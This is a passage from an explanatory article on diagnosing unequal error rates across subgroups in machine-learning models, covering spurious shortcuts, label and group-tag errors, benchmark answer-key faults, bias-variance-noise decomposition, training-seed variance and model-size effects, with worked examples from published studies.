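Other studies have found large benefits from balancing, and Rolf and colleagues mention face recognition companies that reduced errors by collecting more faces from neglected groups. These results are compatible with slopes near zero, because a larger share helps if the model needs different features for the group, as with side-view X-rays, but not if it already applies the same features successfully to both groups. In Waterbirds, by contrast, balancing equalises combinations of background and label, so the background no longer predicts the label. Changing a group's overall share, as in the eleven training sets, may leave such a shortcut almost intact.

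*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by the same team, describes a real case in which a chest X-ray model performed better for one sex than for the other, and resampling the training data by sex didn't close the gap. Later work found that chest drains and heart-monitor wires were more common in one sex, and that the model used them to predict disease. When researchers balanced the test images for drains and wires, the model did equally well on both sexes, so a shortage of one sex hadn't caused the gap.

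The team simulated this situation in four image and text datasets, where an artefact such as a pacemaker agreed with the label in 95% of one group's examples and 80% of the other's. They tested four standard methods for reducing bias, using up to 15 ways of dividing the data into groups. The choice of groups strongly affected the results, and some choices did worse than standard training. Reweighting methods did best when the chosen groups allowed the weights to bring the training data close to the unbiased test distribution.

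Balancing by sex fails here because the two sexes are already equally common in this design. With that split, the artefact agrees with the label in 87.5% of all examples. Equalising the four combinations of artefact and label lowers the agreement to 50%, so the artefact no longer helps to predict the disease.

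## Why a group's error rate does not reveal its cause

A clinic tests a diagnostic model on 1,000 of its images and counts 200 errors, a much higher rate than at other clinics. Any of these situations would produce that count:

- **Wrong test labels.** The recorded diagnosis is wrong for 200 patients, and the model is right about everyone.
- **Unreadable images.** 400 images show nothing useful. Half of those patients are sick, so the model guesses and is wrong 200 times.
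- **A missing subtype.** 200 patients have a form of the disease that never appeared in the training data, and the model misses all of them.

Different actions bring the error count down in each case. The table assumes that every repair works perfectly.

| What the clinic does | Wrong test labels | Unreadable images | Missing subtype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Has experts correct the labels | 0 | 200 | 200 |
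| Replaces the unreadable images with sharp ones | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| Adds examples of the subtype and retrains | 200 | 200 | 0 |

Sorting the errors by type may not help. Suppose the records list 500 of the patients as sick and all 200 errors are missed cases. Annotators may have recorded 200 healthy patients as sick. The model may call every unreadable image healthy, since no other guess would be more accurate when half of the patients are sick. Or the model may be failing to detect the subtype. In each case the clinic sees 300 sick patients found, 200 missed and 500 healthy patients correctly cleared.

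The causes can also occur together. If a share $a$ of the labels is wrong, a share $u$ of the images is unreadable, a share $m$ of the patients has the missing subtype, and none of these overlap, the error rate is $a + u/2 + m$. One measured rate can't determine all three shares. The 200 errors could come from 100 wrong labels, 100 unreadable images and 50 patients with the subtype, in which case fixing any one cause would remove at most half of them.

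### Opposing explanations of the same data

More detailed statistics don't remove the problem. Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023), in *No Fair Lunch*, argue that for any training dataset one can construct opposing causal explanations that fit the observed data equally well. Jones and Glocker repeat the claim. Applied to a failing group, the argument runs as follows:

1. An evaluation has the inputs, the recorded labels, the group memberships and the model's predictions. It doesn't have the patients' true conditions.
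2. Different processes can produce exactly the same records.
3. Any statistic calculated from those records then has the same value whichever process produced them.
4. The processes may need different repairs, so choosing a repair takes an assumption or evidence from outside the records.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, which a small example can illustrate. In group A, 500 of 1,000 patients are sick. A shadow appears on the X-rays of 400 sick patients and 100 healthy ones, and every label is correct. Group B also has 1,000 patients, with these records:

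| Group B | Recorded as sick | Recorded as healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | 300 | 200 |
| No shadow | 75 | 425 |

Two different explanations produce exactly the numbers in the table. Group B may be just like group A, except that annotators missed a quarter of its sick patients. Or every label may be correct, with only 375 sick patients in group B and harmless shadows more common there (32% of healthy patients, compared with 20% in group A).

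A model that diagnoses disease whenever an image contains a shadow has a measured error rate of 20% in group A and 27.5% in group B. If the gap exists only because annotators missed cases, the model's true error rate in group B is also 20%. If the labels are correct, the model does make more errors in group B, and relabelling won't close the gap.

### Three places where a group can matter

Jones and Glocker describe three basic causal structures. They split an image into disease features $x_Z$ and features $x_A$ that indicate the patient's group. A dataset is unbiased if the group features add nothing to the prediction of the label $y$ once the disease features are known:

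$$p(y \mid x_Z, x_A) = p(y \mid x_Z)$$

Group membership can break this equality by affecting how common the disease is, how it looks, or how annotators label it. Jones and colleagues give two medical examples of each.

| Structure | A difference worth keeping | A difference to remove |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence disparity | Alzheimer's disease is more common in older people | Unequal access to a skin clinic distorts how common a disease seems in each group |
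| Presentation disparity | Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their tissue differs in density | Referral policies send patients for ultrasound at different stages of a disease |
| Annotation disparity | Doctors take age into account when they diagnose osteoporosis | Software extracts labels less accurately from reports in some languages |

According to Jones and colleagues, observational data alone can't distinguish the two causal structures in a pair, yet the right response depends on which one is present. One popular technique trains a network to remove information about group membership from its internal representation. That may be sensible if unequal access to a clinic created the association. For Alzheimer's disease, it would hide the patient's age, a real risk factor, from the model. Jones and Glocker prove that if the test data have the same distribution as the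 training data, this technique either removes nothing that standard training would have used or discards useful information.

The remedies also differ between structures. For unwanted prevalence disparities, Jones and colleagues consider resampling sound in theory. For unwanted presentation disparities, they know of no general remedy except collecting better data. Annotation disparities may require relabelling under one consistent policy, and until then the evaluation has no reliable labels to measure against.

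### What outside information can settle

The argument applies only to the existing records, and a little outside information can defeat it. In the shadow example, tissue samples from 50 randomly chosen group B patients recorded as healthy would reveal about 10 sick ones if annotators had missed cases, and none if the labels were correct. Retraining after a repair also provides new evidence, because it shows the effect of changing the data.

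Background knowledge can also help. If doctors know that harmless shadows are equally common in both groups, they can rule out the explanation that assumes the labels are correct. Jones and colleagues accept that statistical tests may be enough in fields where datasets share a known causal structure, but they doubt that medical imaging is such a field because scanners, patients and diagnostic procedures vary so much.

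People who agree on why a model fails for a group can still disagree about whether the model should use a difference between groups. The answer also depends on whether the difference will persist where the model is used, and sometimes on ethics.

### Wrong answers in the test set

If a model for a two-class task has a true error rate $e$, and a share $\nu$ of the test labels is wrong independently of the model's mistakes, the measured error rate is

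$$e + \nu(1 - 2e)$$

If a model's true error rate is 5% in each of two groups, but 2% of the test labels are wrong in one group and 15% in the other, the measured error rates are 6.8% and 18.5%, and the whole gap comes from the test labels.

Northcutt and colleagues showed in 2021 that label errors were pervasive in widely used test sets, as Land and Bikel (2026) recount in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. Gema and colleagues later found enough errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models, to change the models' ranking.

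For *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) gave questions from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In most of the benchmarks, faults in the benchmark itself caused more than half of the models' apparent failures.

Few of those faults were wrong answers. In the fourteen benchmarks with separate counts, Vendrow and colleagues corrected 26 answers and discarded 310 badly written questions. Reading-comprehension tests accounted for 193 of the discarded questions, largely because nobody could list every acceptable answer. The other eleven benchmarks had 117 bad questions and only 10 wrong answers. Some of the bad questions are low-quality inputs that a corrected answer key can't repair, such as a maths problem about a curve whose equations are missing.

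The faulty questions also hid real failures. When asked which of two events happened second, several leading models of January 2025 named the first event more than 85% of the time. A developer who dismissed the last few per cent of errors as label noise would have missed this error slice.

Recent audits of medical benchmarks have also found many faults. In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025), an AI auditor flagged 279 of 1,047 test answers in MedCalc, a benchmark of medical calculations, as likely errors. The flagged answers came from 40 of the 55 kinds of question, and physicians agreed with the auditor in all seven reviews.

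*From Small to Large* (2026) describes an audit of 612 medical questions. On most of them, the four leading models had been divided or all twelve models tested had failed. The AI auditor didn't see the models' answers. A second AI reviewer was told to defend the published answer but still rejected it for 125 questions. Because the audit concentrated on questions that models found difficult, this result can't be used to estimate the benchmark's overall error rate. Removing the 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the ranking almost unchanged.

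Outright mistakes were rare here too. The reviewer confirmed 60 faults among the questions that divided the leading models. The question was ambiguous or flawed in 39 cases, another answer was equally defensible in 15, the answer was outdated in 2, and it was wrong in only 4.

### Hard questions and wrong answer keys

Disagreement from most models does not prove that the answer key is wrong. The medical audit included 94 questions on which at least eight of the twelve models gave the same answer, which differed from the key. The audit confirmed a fault in 59 of these questions but not in the other 35.

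Land and Bikel compare weak and strong models instead. On a hard question with a correct key, stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones. On a question with a wrong key, they tend to match it less often. The probability that a model matches the key is

$$P = c + (d - c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big)$$

where $\theta$ is the model's ability, $b$ the question's difficulty, $a$ how sharply the question separates weak models from strong ones, and $\sigma$ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. For very weak models the probability approaches $c$, and for very strong ones it approaches $d$. Land and Bikel fit the formula to each question twice, once with $d = 1$ and once with $d = 0$, and flag the question if $d = 0$ fits better.

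They applied the test to the answers of 114 models on seven benchmarks, and another language model classified 95% of the 200 most suspicious keys as wrong. It based this on assessments from several strong models, so mistakes shared by those models could have inflated the figure. An ambiguous question, or one too hard for even the strongest models, can also produce a low $d$.

The number of confirmed label errors also depends on who judges them. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) examines HH-RLHF, a dataset in which people chose the better of two chatbot answers. One AI judge found 191 errors among 450 suspicious test labels, while a majority of judges confirmed only 118. The judges differed mainly in how readily they called a label wrong. When a label is wrong, a model that prefers the better answer loses points.

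### Wrong group labels

Developers often use software to tag images by attribute. False tags mix other images into a group, which can hide a gap between its error rate and that of other groups.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, propose a correction. Let $e_1$ and $e_0$ be the model's error rates on tagged and untagged images. Let $\pi_1$ be the share of tagged images that really belong to the group, and $\pi_0$ the share of untagged images that really don't. The group's estimated error rate is

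$$e_{\text{group}} = \frac{\pi_0 e_1 - (1 - \pi_1)e_0}{\pi_1 + \pi_0 - 1}$$

For example, if the model is wrong on 30% of tagged and 5% of untagged images, with $\pi_1 = 0.60$ and $\pi_0 = 0.95$, the corrected error rate is 48%. When the tags carry almost no information about the group, the denominator approaches zero and the method discards the result.

People check only 60 images per attribute to estimate how accurate the tags are. If 36 of 60 tagged images really belong to the group, the 95% confidence interval for $\pi_1$ runs from about 47% to 71%. In the example, the corrected error rate could be from 41% to 61%, even if the other numbers are exact.

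The formula also assumes that the model does equally well on images that the software tagged correctly and on similar images that it tagged wrongly. This assumption can fail because a dark or partly hidden face may cause errors in both the tagging software and the model. Gannamaneni and colleagues tested the correction on face photographs, using a model that often misclassified people in hats as objects.

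| Group | Observed error rate | Corrected | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women wearing hats | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| People wearing hats, without beards | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |

The correction brought the estimate much closer to the truth for women in hats. For people without beards, it changed the estimate from 0.18 too low to 0.18 too high.

### Small groups and long searches

Some gaps between groups' error rates are due to chance. If a model is wrong on 12 of a clinic's 40 images, the 95% Wilson interval, a standard confidence interval for proportions, runs from 18% to 45%, so an underlying error rate of 20% is plausible. With 300 errors in 1,000 images, the interval is 27% to 33%.

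A large group may still contain few of the cases used to calculate a particular measure. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, 1,696 test images showed a collapsed lung. The model's accuracy at detecting an enlarged heart in these images had a margin of error of 0.01. Its sensitivity, which is calculated only from patients with an enlarged heart, was 0.39 with a margin of 0.25.

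Searching through many groups produces false alarms. Nine yes-or-no attributes, used singly or in pairs, define 162 groups. If the model did equally well on all of them, testing each at the 5% level would still flag about eight. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which lowers the threshold for each group to about 0.03%. That prevents most false alarms but makes real gaps in small groups harder to confirm.

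A search algorithm with access to the model's errors could put them all in one group, which would then have a 100% error rate. To guard against such artefacts, developers can define the groups on one set of data and measure the errors on another. The chest X-ray study did this, with about 22,000 images in each set, and compared each group with all the remaining images. After a Bonferroni correction, accuracy still differed significantly for 11 of the 15 groups that the algorithm had found. Those gaps are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the tests don't identify their causes.

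### When the best possible model is unequal

Groups can have different error rates even when nothing is wrong with the labels, the number of examples or the model. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even an optimal model generally performs differently across groups whose data distributions differ.

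Suppose the best possible model is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 30% of hard ones. Its error rate is then 25% in a group where 80% of cases are hard and 10% in a group where 20% are hard. Training on more examples from the first group can't close this gap.

Pfohl and colleagues suggest comparing each group with a reweighted population. Developers choose a characteristic, such as the difficulty of a case, and weight the whole population so that it has the group's mix of that characteristic. They then calculate

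$$T_a = \mathbb{E}[m \mid A = a] - M_a$$

where $m$ is a performance measure, the first term is its average in group $a$, and $M_a$ is its average in the reweighted population. In the example, a population weighted to contain 80% hard cases also has an error rate of 25%, so $T_a$ is zero and difficulty explains the gap.

Which characteristic to control for depends on how the groups differ. If they differ only in their mix of inputs, controlling for the inputs is enough. If they differ only in the prevalence of the disease, controlling for the true label works, provided the model doesn't use group membership. When Pfohl and colleagues applied the method to US census data, differences in inputs explained more of the gaps between racial and ethnic groups for predictions of income than for predictions of public health insurance coverage.

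But a $T_a$ of zero doesn't rule out a problem with the model or its training data. The model might be wrong on 30% of hard cases only because it trained on too few of them, while a better model would be wrong on 10%, and $T_a$ would still be zero. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish errors caused by a poor fit from errors that would remain with an optimal model.

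The comparison is also uninformative when the inputs identify the group, as chest X-rays often do. Weighting the population to match the group's inputs then gives almost all the weight to the group's own members. The group is effectively compared with itself, so the difference is close to zero whatever the cause of its errors.

### Remedies that undo each other

A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse because some remedies are opposites. Mislabeled examples and rare examples both tend to have a high loss. A common way to clean data is to delete high-loss examples, while several methods for helping rare groups give high-loss examples more weight.

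A training set of 10,000 images might include 300 with wrong labels and 100 correctly labelled images of a rare subtype. If these 400 have the highest losses, deleting them removes every wrong label but also the entire subtype. Giving them ten times the weight raises the subtype's share of the total weight from 1% to 7%, but also raises the wrong labels' share from 3% to 22%.

In *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (October 2026), Jo, Kim and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect such methods by randomly flipping a share of the training labels in Waterbirds. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent. The JTT figures come from earlier work.

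| Method | What it does | No labels flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Focuses on the group with the highest loss | 90.6 | 72.9 | 54.3 | 52.2 |
| JTT | Repeats examples that a first model got wrong | 84.6 | 56.5 | 6.0 | 2.7 |
| AFR | Retrains the last layer with more weight on poorly fitted examples | 88.3 | 58.7 | 61.2 | 52.9 |
| KNN-RAD | Corrects labels using similar images, then retrains the last layer | 91.0 | 82.4 | 74.7 | 68.9 |
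| POTER | Favours examples that match a reference set | 90.9 | 89.4 | 87.9 | 85.3 |

Accuracy fell most for the three methods that rely on losses or mistakes. But on a dataset of online comments, 30% noise reduced AFR's worst-group accuracy only from 66.2% to 63.3%. Jo and colleagues attribute this partly to AFR's tuning, which selected nearly equal weights for all examples and so largely removed the emphasis on high losses.

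They then flipped labels only in the two scarce combinations, landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

| Wrong labels within the scarce combinations | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN-RAD | 88.1 | 77.5 | 72.6 | 52.9 | 17.9 | 7.5 |
| POTER | 90.0 | 89.0 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 82.4 | 78.3 |

Only 240 of the 4,795 training images show these combinations, so even at 60% noise about 144 labels are wrong, or 3% of the training set. These lowered KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy far more than roughly 1,440 wrong labels spread over all the images, which left it at 68.9%. KNN-RAD detects a wrong label by comparing it with the labels of similar images. When most images in a small group are mislabeled, similar images are likely to have the same wrong label. The effect was weaker on CelebA, where Jo and colleagues flipped only the labels of blond men. KNN-RAD's accuracy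 fell from 79.4% at 10% noise to 63.7% at 60%, and POTER's fell from 90.6% to 84.8%.

POTER, the team's method, compares each training image with validation images with the same label from the scarce combinations. A landbird mislabelled as a waterbird gets little weight because it looks unlike the validation waterbirds. A correctly labelled waterbird on land gets more weight than an ordinary waterbird on water, which fits the shortcut.

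This works because the reference labels provide information that the training set lacks. The other methods in the tables also used group labels from the validation set, so those labels alone don't explain POTER's advantage. The quality of the reference labels matters more than their number. With the training labels unchanged, POTER still reached 89.8% accuracy with a tenth of the 599 reference images, but its accuracy fell to 82.5% when 30% of the reference labels were flipped.

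## Separating data causes from model causes

Correcting labels or collecting more examples may not help much if a group's errors come mainly from the model. One way to investigate is to train the same kind of model on many samples of data. *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits a group's expected error into variance, from errors that vary between samples; bias, from errors that recur with almost every sample; and noise, from errors that would remain even with the best possible model.

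### Noise, bias and variance

Suppose a developer trains one model on each of many datasets of the same size from the same population, then runs every model on one input $x$. The optimal prediction $y^*$ is the label that $x$ most often has, so no classifier can be wrong less often on $x$ than one that predicts $y^*$. The main prediction $\tilde{y}$ is the majority vote of the trained models.

| Term | Value at the input $x$ |
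|---|---|
| Noise, $N$ | Probability that the recorded label differs from the optimal prediction |
| Bias, $B$ | 1 if the main prediction differs from the optimal one, otherwise 0 |
| Variance, $V$ | Share of trained models that disagree with the main prediction |

When a model predicts a number and the loss is the squared error, the expected error is simply the sum of noise, squared bias and variance, as *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) explains. Zero-one loss, which counts each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0, needs signs because two mistakes can cancel. A model that departs from the optimal prediction is right whenever the recorded label departs from it too. With two classes, the expected error at $x$ is

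$$(2p - 1)N + B + sV$$

where $p$ is the share of trained models that give the optimal prediction. The sign $s$ is $+1$ if the main prediction is optimal and $-1$ if it isn't.

For example, suppose an input has noise of 0.10 and a correct main prediction, and 15% of the trained models disagree with that prediction. Then $p$ is 0.85, the noise has a weight of 0.70, and the error is $0.70 \times 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.22$. A direct count gives the same answer, since 85% of the models are wrong 10% of the time and the other 15% are wrong 90% of the time.

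If the main prediction is wrong and 15% of the models differ from it, the error is $-0.70 \times 0.10 + 1 - 0.15 = 0.78$. Because those 15% are right, a majority vote would remove the variance but raise the error to 0.90.

Averaging these signed terms over a group's inputs gives the group's expected error, and the gap between two groups is

$$\left|(\bar{N}_0 - \bar{N}_1) + (\bar{B}_0 - \bar{B}_1) + (\bar{V}_0 - \bar{V}_1)\right|$$

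More examples reduce variance, and a more suitable type of model reduces bias. Only new information about each case, such as a further medical test, reduces noise.

### Unequal noise

Chen and colleagues prove that if noise differs between two groups, no model can have the same expected error in both unless it gets additional information or has more bias or variance than the optimal classifier. This is because the error gap is zero only if differences in bias and variance exactly offset the difference in noise, and the optimal classifier has no bias or variance.

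If the lowest possible error rate is 10% in one group and 4% in the other, the two rates can only be equal at 10% or above. Without better inputs for the first group, making the rates equal adds at least six percentage points of avoidable error to the second.

### A learning curve for each group

Variance usually shrinks as the training set grows, while noise stays the same. Chen and colleagues therefore retrain the model on subsets of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error:

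$$\text{error} = a\,n^{-b} + d$$

Here $n$ is the number of training examples from the group, $a$ and $b$ describe the part of the error that more data removes, and $d$ is the error level the curve approaches as $n$ grows. The allocation law of Rolf and colleagues adds a term for examples from other groups. The next table compares two invented groups with $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$.

| | First group | Second group |
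|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 400 | 10,000 |
| $d$ | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Error now | 15% | 15% |
| Error with four times the data | 10% | 14% |

The groups have the same error rate today, but collecting more data is worthwhile only for the first.

### Incomes, intensive care and book reviews

Chen and colleagues first applied the method to the Adult census records, which describe 32,561 people. They used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. The forest missed 38.8% of high-earning men and 44.8% of high-earning women. It also wrongly classified 11.1% of lower-earning men as high earners, compared with 3.3% of lower-earning women.

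Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. Extrapolating the fitted curves to unlimited data gives a gap of about 4 points in missed high earners and about 8 points in false alarms. The measured gap in false alarms was already 7.8 points, so more data would probably not close it.

Noise may explain what remains, but the two estimates of it are incompatible. One method, based on how often similar people have different incomes, put the lowest possible error rate at 10% to 19% for men and 4% to 7% for women. Another put it at no more than 4.0% for men and 2.7% for women. The estimates are alike only in that both have a higher upper limit for men.

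The gap between women and men was widest among managers and executives, where the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. In other occupations, it missed 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the recorded variables may explain managers' salaries better for men than for women. If so, more detailed job categories could help.

The second experiment used clinical notes from the first 48 hours of intensive care to predict which of 25,879 patients would die in hospital. Group size didn't reliably predict how well the model performed. Hispanic patients made up about 3% of the total but had the lowest loss, below that of white patients, who made up about 71%. Across five ethnic groups, error rates ranged from 12% to 30% for cancer patients and from 5% to 20% for cardiac patients. More training data didn't reliably reduce the errors for cancer patients,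 so Chen and colleagues recommended adding laboratory results and fuller medical histories.

In the third experiment, a model predicted star ratings from the text of 13,244 book reviews, 18% of them for books by women. The mean squared error was 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. The fitted curves levelled off at 0.0013 and 0.0011, which suggests almost no difference in noise. But these values are implausibly low, because they imply that a model trained on enough reviews could predict ratings almost perfectly, and people who write similar reviews don't always give the same number of stars.

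Changing the amount of data for one group is a more direct and convincing test. Chen and colleagues kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and raised the number for women's books from a tenth of that to 1,939. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's.

### What the curves can't separate

The level $d$ contains both noise and any bias that more data can't remove. Suppose a disease is common at very low and very high values of a blood test but rare in between. A model that can use only one cut-off will keep making mistakes that a model with two cut-offs could avoid with the same test, however many patients it trains on. A developer who assumes $d$ is all noise might pay for a new test when a more flexible model would be enough.

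If a more flexible model's curve levels off lower on the same data, at least part of the old $d$ was bias. If it doesn't, the remainder isn't necessarily noise, because both models may share the same bias. Chen and colleagues point out that noise is independent of the model and so cancels in such comparisons. The cancellation is exact for squared error but only approximate for zero-one loss, where the weight on the noise depends on how often the models give the optimal prediction.

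Different data defects can produce the same amount of noise. A group could have a noise value of 0.10 because 10% of its labels were flipped at random, or because 20% of its images are unreadable and half of the patients in those images are sick, even if every label is correct.

Consistent mislabelling produces no noise, because it changes what the model is trained to predict. If annotators always label patients with one subtype of a disease as healthy, the label for that subtype is perfectly predictable. A model that learns this rule misses every patient with the subtype, but its noise, bias and variance on them are all zero if the test labels contain the same error. Chen and colleagues explicitly exclude historical bias in labels from their analysis.

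A learning curve may also not have the shape that standard formulas assume. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, collected learning curves for many types of model on 265 datasets and tested whether error fell steadily with diminishing returns. About 14% of the curves departed significantly from this pattern, and standard formulas fitted those curves much less well. The share was 3.0% for random forests and 5.3% for logistic regression, the main models in the experiments on incomes and intensive care, but 27.9% for multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of neural network.

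Curves for single groups are probably harder still because they use fewer examples, and Alloula and colleagues found fits of Rolf's law too unstable to use. *New Multiple Descent Phenomena Induced by Heterogeneous Data* (2026) derives separate bias and variance terms for two groups that share one model, and these terms depend on the training data from both groups. A curve that counts only a group's own examples can therefore miss an important effect of the other group's data.

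*FairTree* (2026) describes an audit that looks for differences in "bias" and "variance" between groups without retraining the model. In simulations with 500 datasets per condition, the audit usually identified the difference correctly when only one kind was present. When both were present, one version of the algorithm was often wrong, while the other was usually right. Variance here means the spread of one model's errors across cases. Unpredictable outcomes also widen that spread, so high variance doesn't show that more training data would help.

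### When more data comes from elsewhere

A learning curve predicts the effect of adding examples from the same population as the old ones, but hospitals often have to borrow data from elsewhere. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, tested how borrowed data affects models, using intensive-care records from 12 US hospitals. For each hospital, they trained a model on 1,000 of its own patients, then added 1,000 more, either from the same hospital or from another.

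At one hospital, every added data source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly all lowered it for patients in the "Other" category. At another, extra data sometimes significantly reduced accuracy for Black patients. Accuracy fell for some groups even when the extra patients came from the same hospital. Neither raising a group's share of the training data nor choosing sources whose patients resembled that group was significantly related to the group's accuracy.

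Tan and colleagues found a much stronger link between a group's accuracy and its mean discrepancy, the difference between the share of the group that the model predicts to be positive and the share that is. Groups with a large discrepancy had low accuracy. This is partly arithmetic, because the error rate can't be smaller than the discrepancy. If 30% of a group are positive and the model predicts 45%, it must be wrong about at least 15% of the group. The best approach in their experiments combined extra data with recalibration, which adjusts a trained model's predicted probabilities to match observed frequencies.

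### Changing the model while the data stay fixed

Developers can test for model-side causes by changing one part of the model or its training while keeping the training and test data the same. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) distinguishes two such causes. Aggregation bias occurs when one model is used for everyone although some groups need a different rule, and learning bias occurs when the objective or regularisation suits some groups better than others.

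| Suspected cause | What to vary | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Random seed | The seed, over several runs | The gap changes greatly between runs |
| Too little capacity | Model size, upwards | The group's training and test errors both fall |
| Too much capacity | Model size, downwards | The group's test error falls, even if the average rises |
| Pruning | Whether to prune the trained model | Pruning raises the group's error more than others' |
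| Training length | The point at which training stops | The group's error changes more than the average |
| Regularisation | Its type and strength | The group's error changes more than the average |
| Preference for simple features | Training on the groups separately or together | The gap is wider after joint training |

The last test is a partial exception, because training on one group alone also removes the other group's data. If a group's errors persist through all of these changes, a data defect becomes more likely, but models of very different designs can still share a weakness. A shared weakness could also explain the skin images that all 25 models misclassified.

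### Predictions that depend on chance

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often models trained in the same way agree about the same person. They trained 101 models on random resamples of the training set and calculated

$$\text{self-consistency} = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

where $B$ is the number of models and $B_0$ and $B_1$ are the numbers that predict each class. This is the probability that two randomly chosen models agree. It is 1 when all models agree and about 0.5 when they are evenly split.

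On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether offenders will commit another crime, about half of the people had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning that at least 19 of the 101 random forests disagreed with the majority prediction for each of them. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were split almost evenly, so the choice of training sample effectively determined the prediction. Self-consistency was almost the same for both racial groups. On an older version of the Adult records, predictions were less consistent for men than for women.

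Cooper and colleagues then took the models' majority vote and withheld any prediction with a self-consistency below 0.75. They conclude that most common fairness benchmarks are close to fair after accounting for variance. However, withholding predictions removes many of the hardest cases. The Adult records were one of two exceptions to their conclusion. There, the gap in missed high earners fell from 6.3 to 4.1 points, but the error rate on the withheld cases was close to 40%. A version that averaged models before deciding what to withhold withheld fewer predictions and left a gap of 5.8 points. Agreement also doesn't imply accuracy, since all 101 models can make the same mistake.

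These models trained on different resamples, so the experiment measures variance due to the data sample. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned a speech recognition model six times on the same 460 hours of recordings, changing only the seed. They also varied how strongly the model compresses the audio. Speech recognition produces a transcript instead of a category, but the same test works for a classifier.

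For Black speakers, the error rate varied by 4.68 percentage points between seeds. The usual 95% confidence interval, computed by resampling the test recordings for a single run, was only 1.76 points wide. Ginjala and colleagues also measured the gap between the best- and worst-served ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. Across nine runs with three seeds and three compression levels, the seed explained 85.3% of the variation in this measure and compression explained 8.3%. For gaps by gender and age, compression explained 87.5% and 90.8% of the variation, respectively.

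Ordinary validation would not have revealed the problem, because the six runs differed by only 0.04 points on recordings like those used in training. On a collection of more varied speech, they differed by 8.57. When the team turned off dropout, which randomly disables parts of the network during training, 78% of the variation in the ethnic gap remained. Most of the variation may therefore come from the order of the training examples, though the team didn't control every source of randomness in the hardware and software.

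The seed mattered less with 960 hours of more varied recordings, causing more variation than compression on only 6 of 30 measures, down from 23. A seed can also change the size of a gap without being its only cause. Black speakers were the worst-served group at every compression level.

### Easy groups first

Models can perform poorly on one group even when the groups are equally large and have the same mix of labels. Bell and Sagun (2022), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built such a case from a set of small photographs. The model had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals in the easy group, and medium-sized mammals from carnivores in the difficult one. They combined the two tasks into one, with flowers and medium-sized mammals in the first class and aquatic mammals and carnivores in the second.

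They first trained a separate model on each group and recorded the accuracy gap $\tilde{d}$, then trained one model on both groups and recorded its gap $d$. The ratio $k = d/\tilde{d}$ is above 1 when joint training widens the gap. Across 30 such combinations, $k$ was 1.19 for ResNet-18, a widely used image network, and 0.84 for LeNet, a much simpler one. A gap of 10 points in separate training would become about 12 points with ResNet-18 and 8 with LeNet. LeNet isn't necessarily the better choice, because simple models had poor accuracy overall and may have learned too little about either group to favour one.

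Bell and Sagun then varied the training of ResNet-18 on the same data. The ratio peaked at around 1.2 early in training and later settled just above 1, so stopping early would leave a larger gap. Widening the network brought the ratio down almost to 1. Weight decay had almost no effect, unlike in the Waterbirds experiment, where strong weight decay severely reduced accuracy on the rarest combination. Penalizing how sharply the output changes with the input lowered the ratio below 1.

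They repeated the comparison with FairFace, a set of face photographs, after giving each racial category the same number of images and the same mix of ages. A ResNet-18 trained on all the categories together to estimate age did worst on faces that annotators had labelled Black. Compared with separate training, joint training widened the gap between these faces and every other category but one. It had the opposite effect for faces labelled white. Balancing the groups doesn't rule out unequal image quality or less accurate age labels, but separate training used the same images, so such defects alone don't readily explain why the gap widened.

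### When a larger model does worse

Larger models have lower average error on many tasks, but they can do worse on small groups. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) found this in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, where they gave each group equal total weight in training and varied only the model's size.

| Data | Model | Worst group's test error |
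|---|---|---|
| CelebA faces (hair colour) | Smallest network | 25.6% |
| CelebA faces (hair colour) | Large networks with no training errors | Over 60% |
| Waterbirds | Best small model | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Best large model with no training errors | 42.4% |

A large model can fit every training example in several ways. It can use a shortcut and memorise the few examples where the shortcut fails, or it can use the real but less clear feature, which may require memorising more examples. Sagawa and colleagues argue that training favours the solution that needs less memorisation. A small model can't memorise the examples where the shortcut fails, so when they are given extra weight, it has to rely on the real feature.

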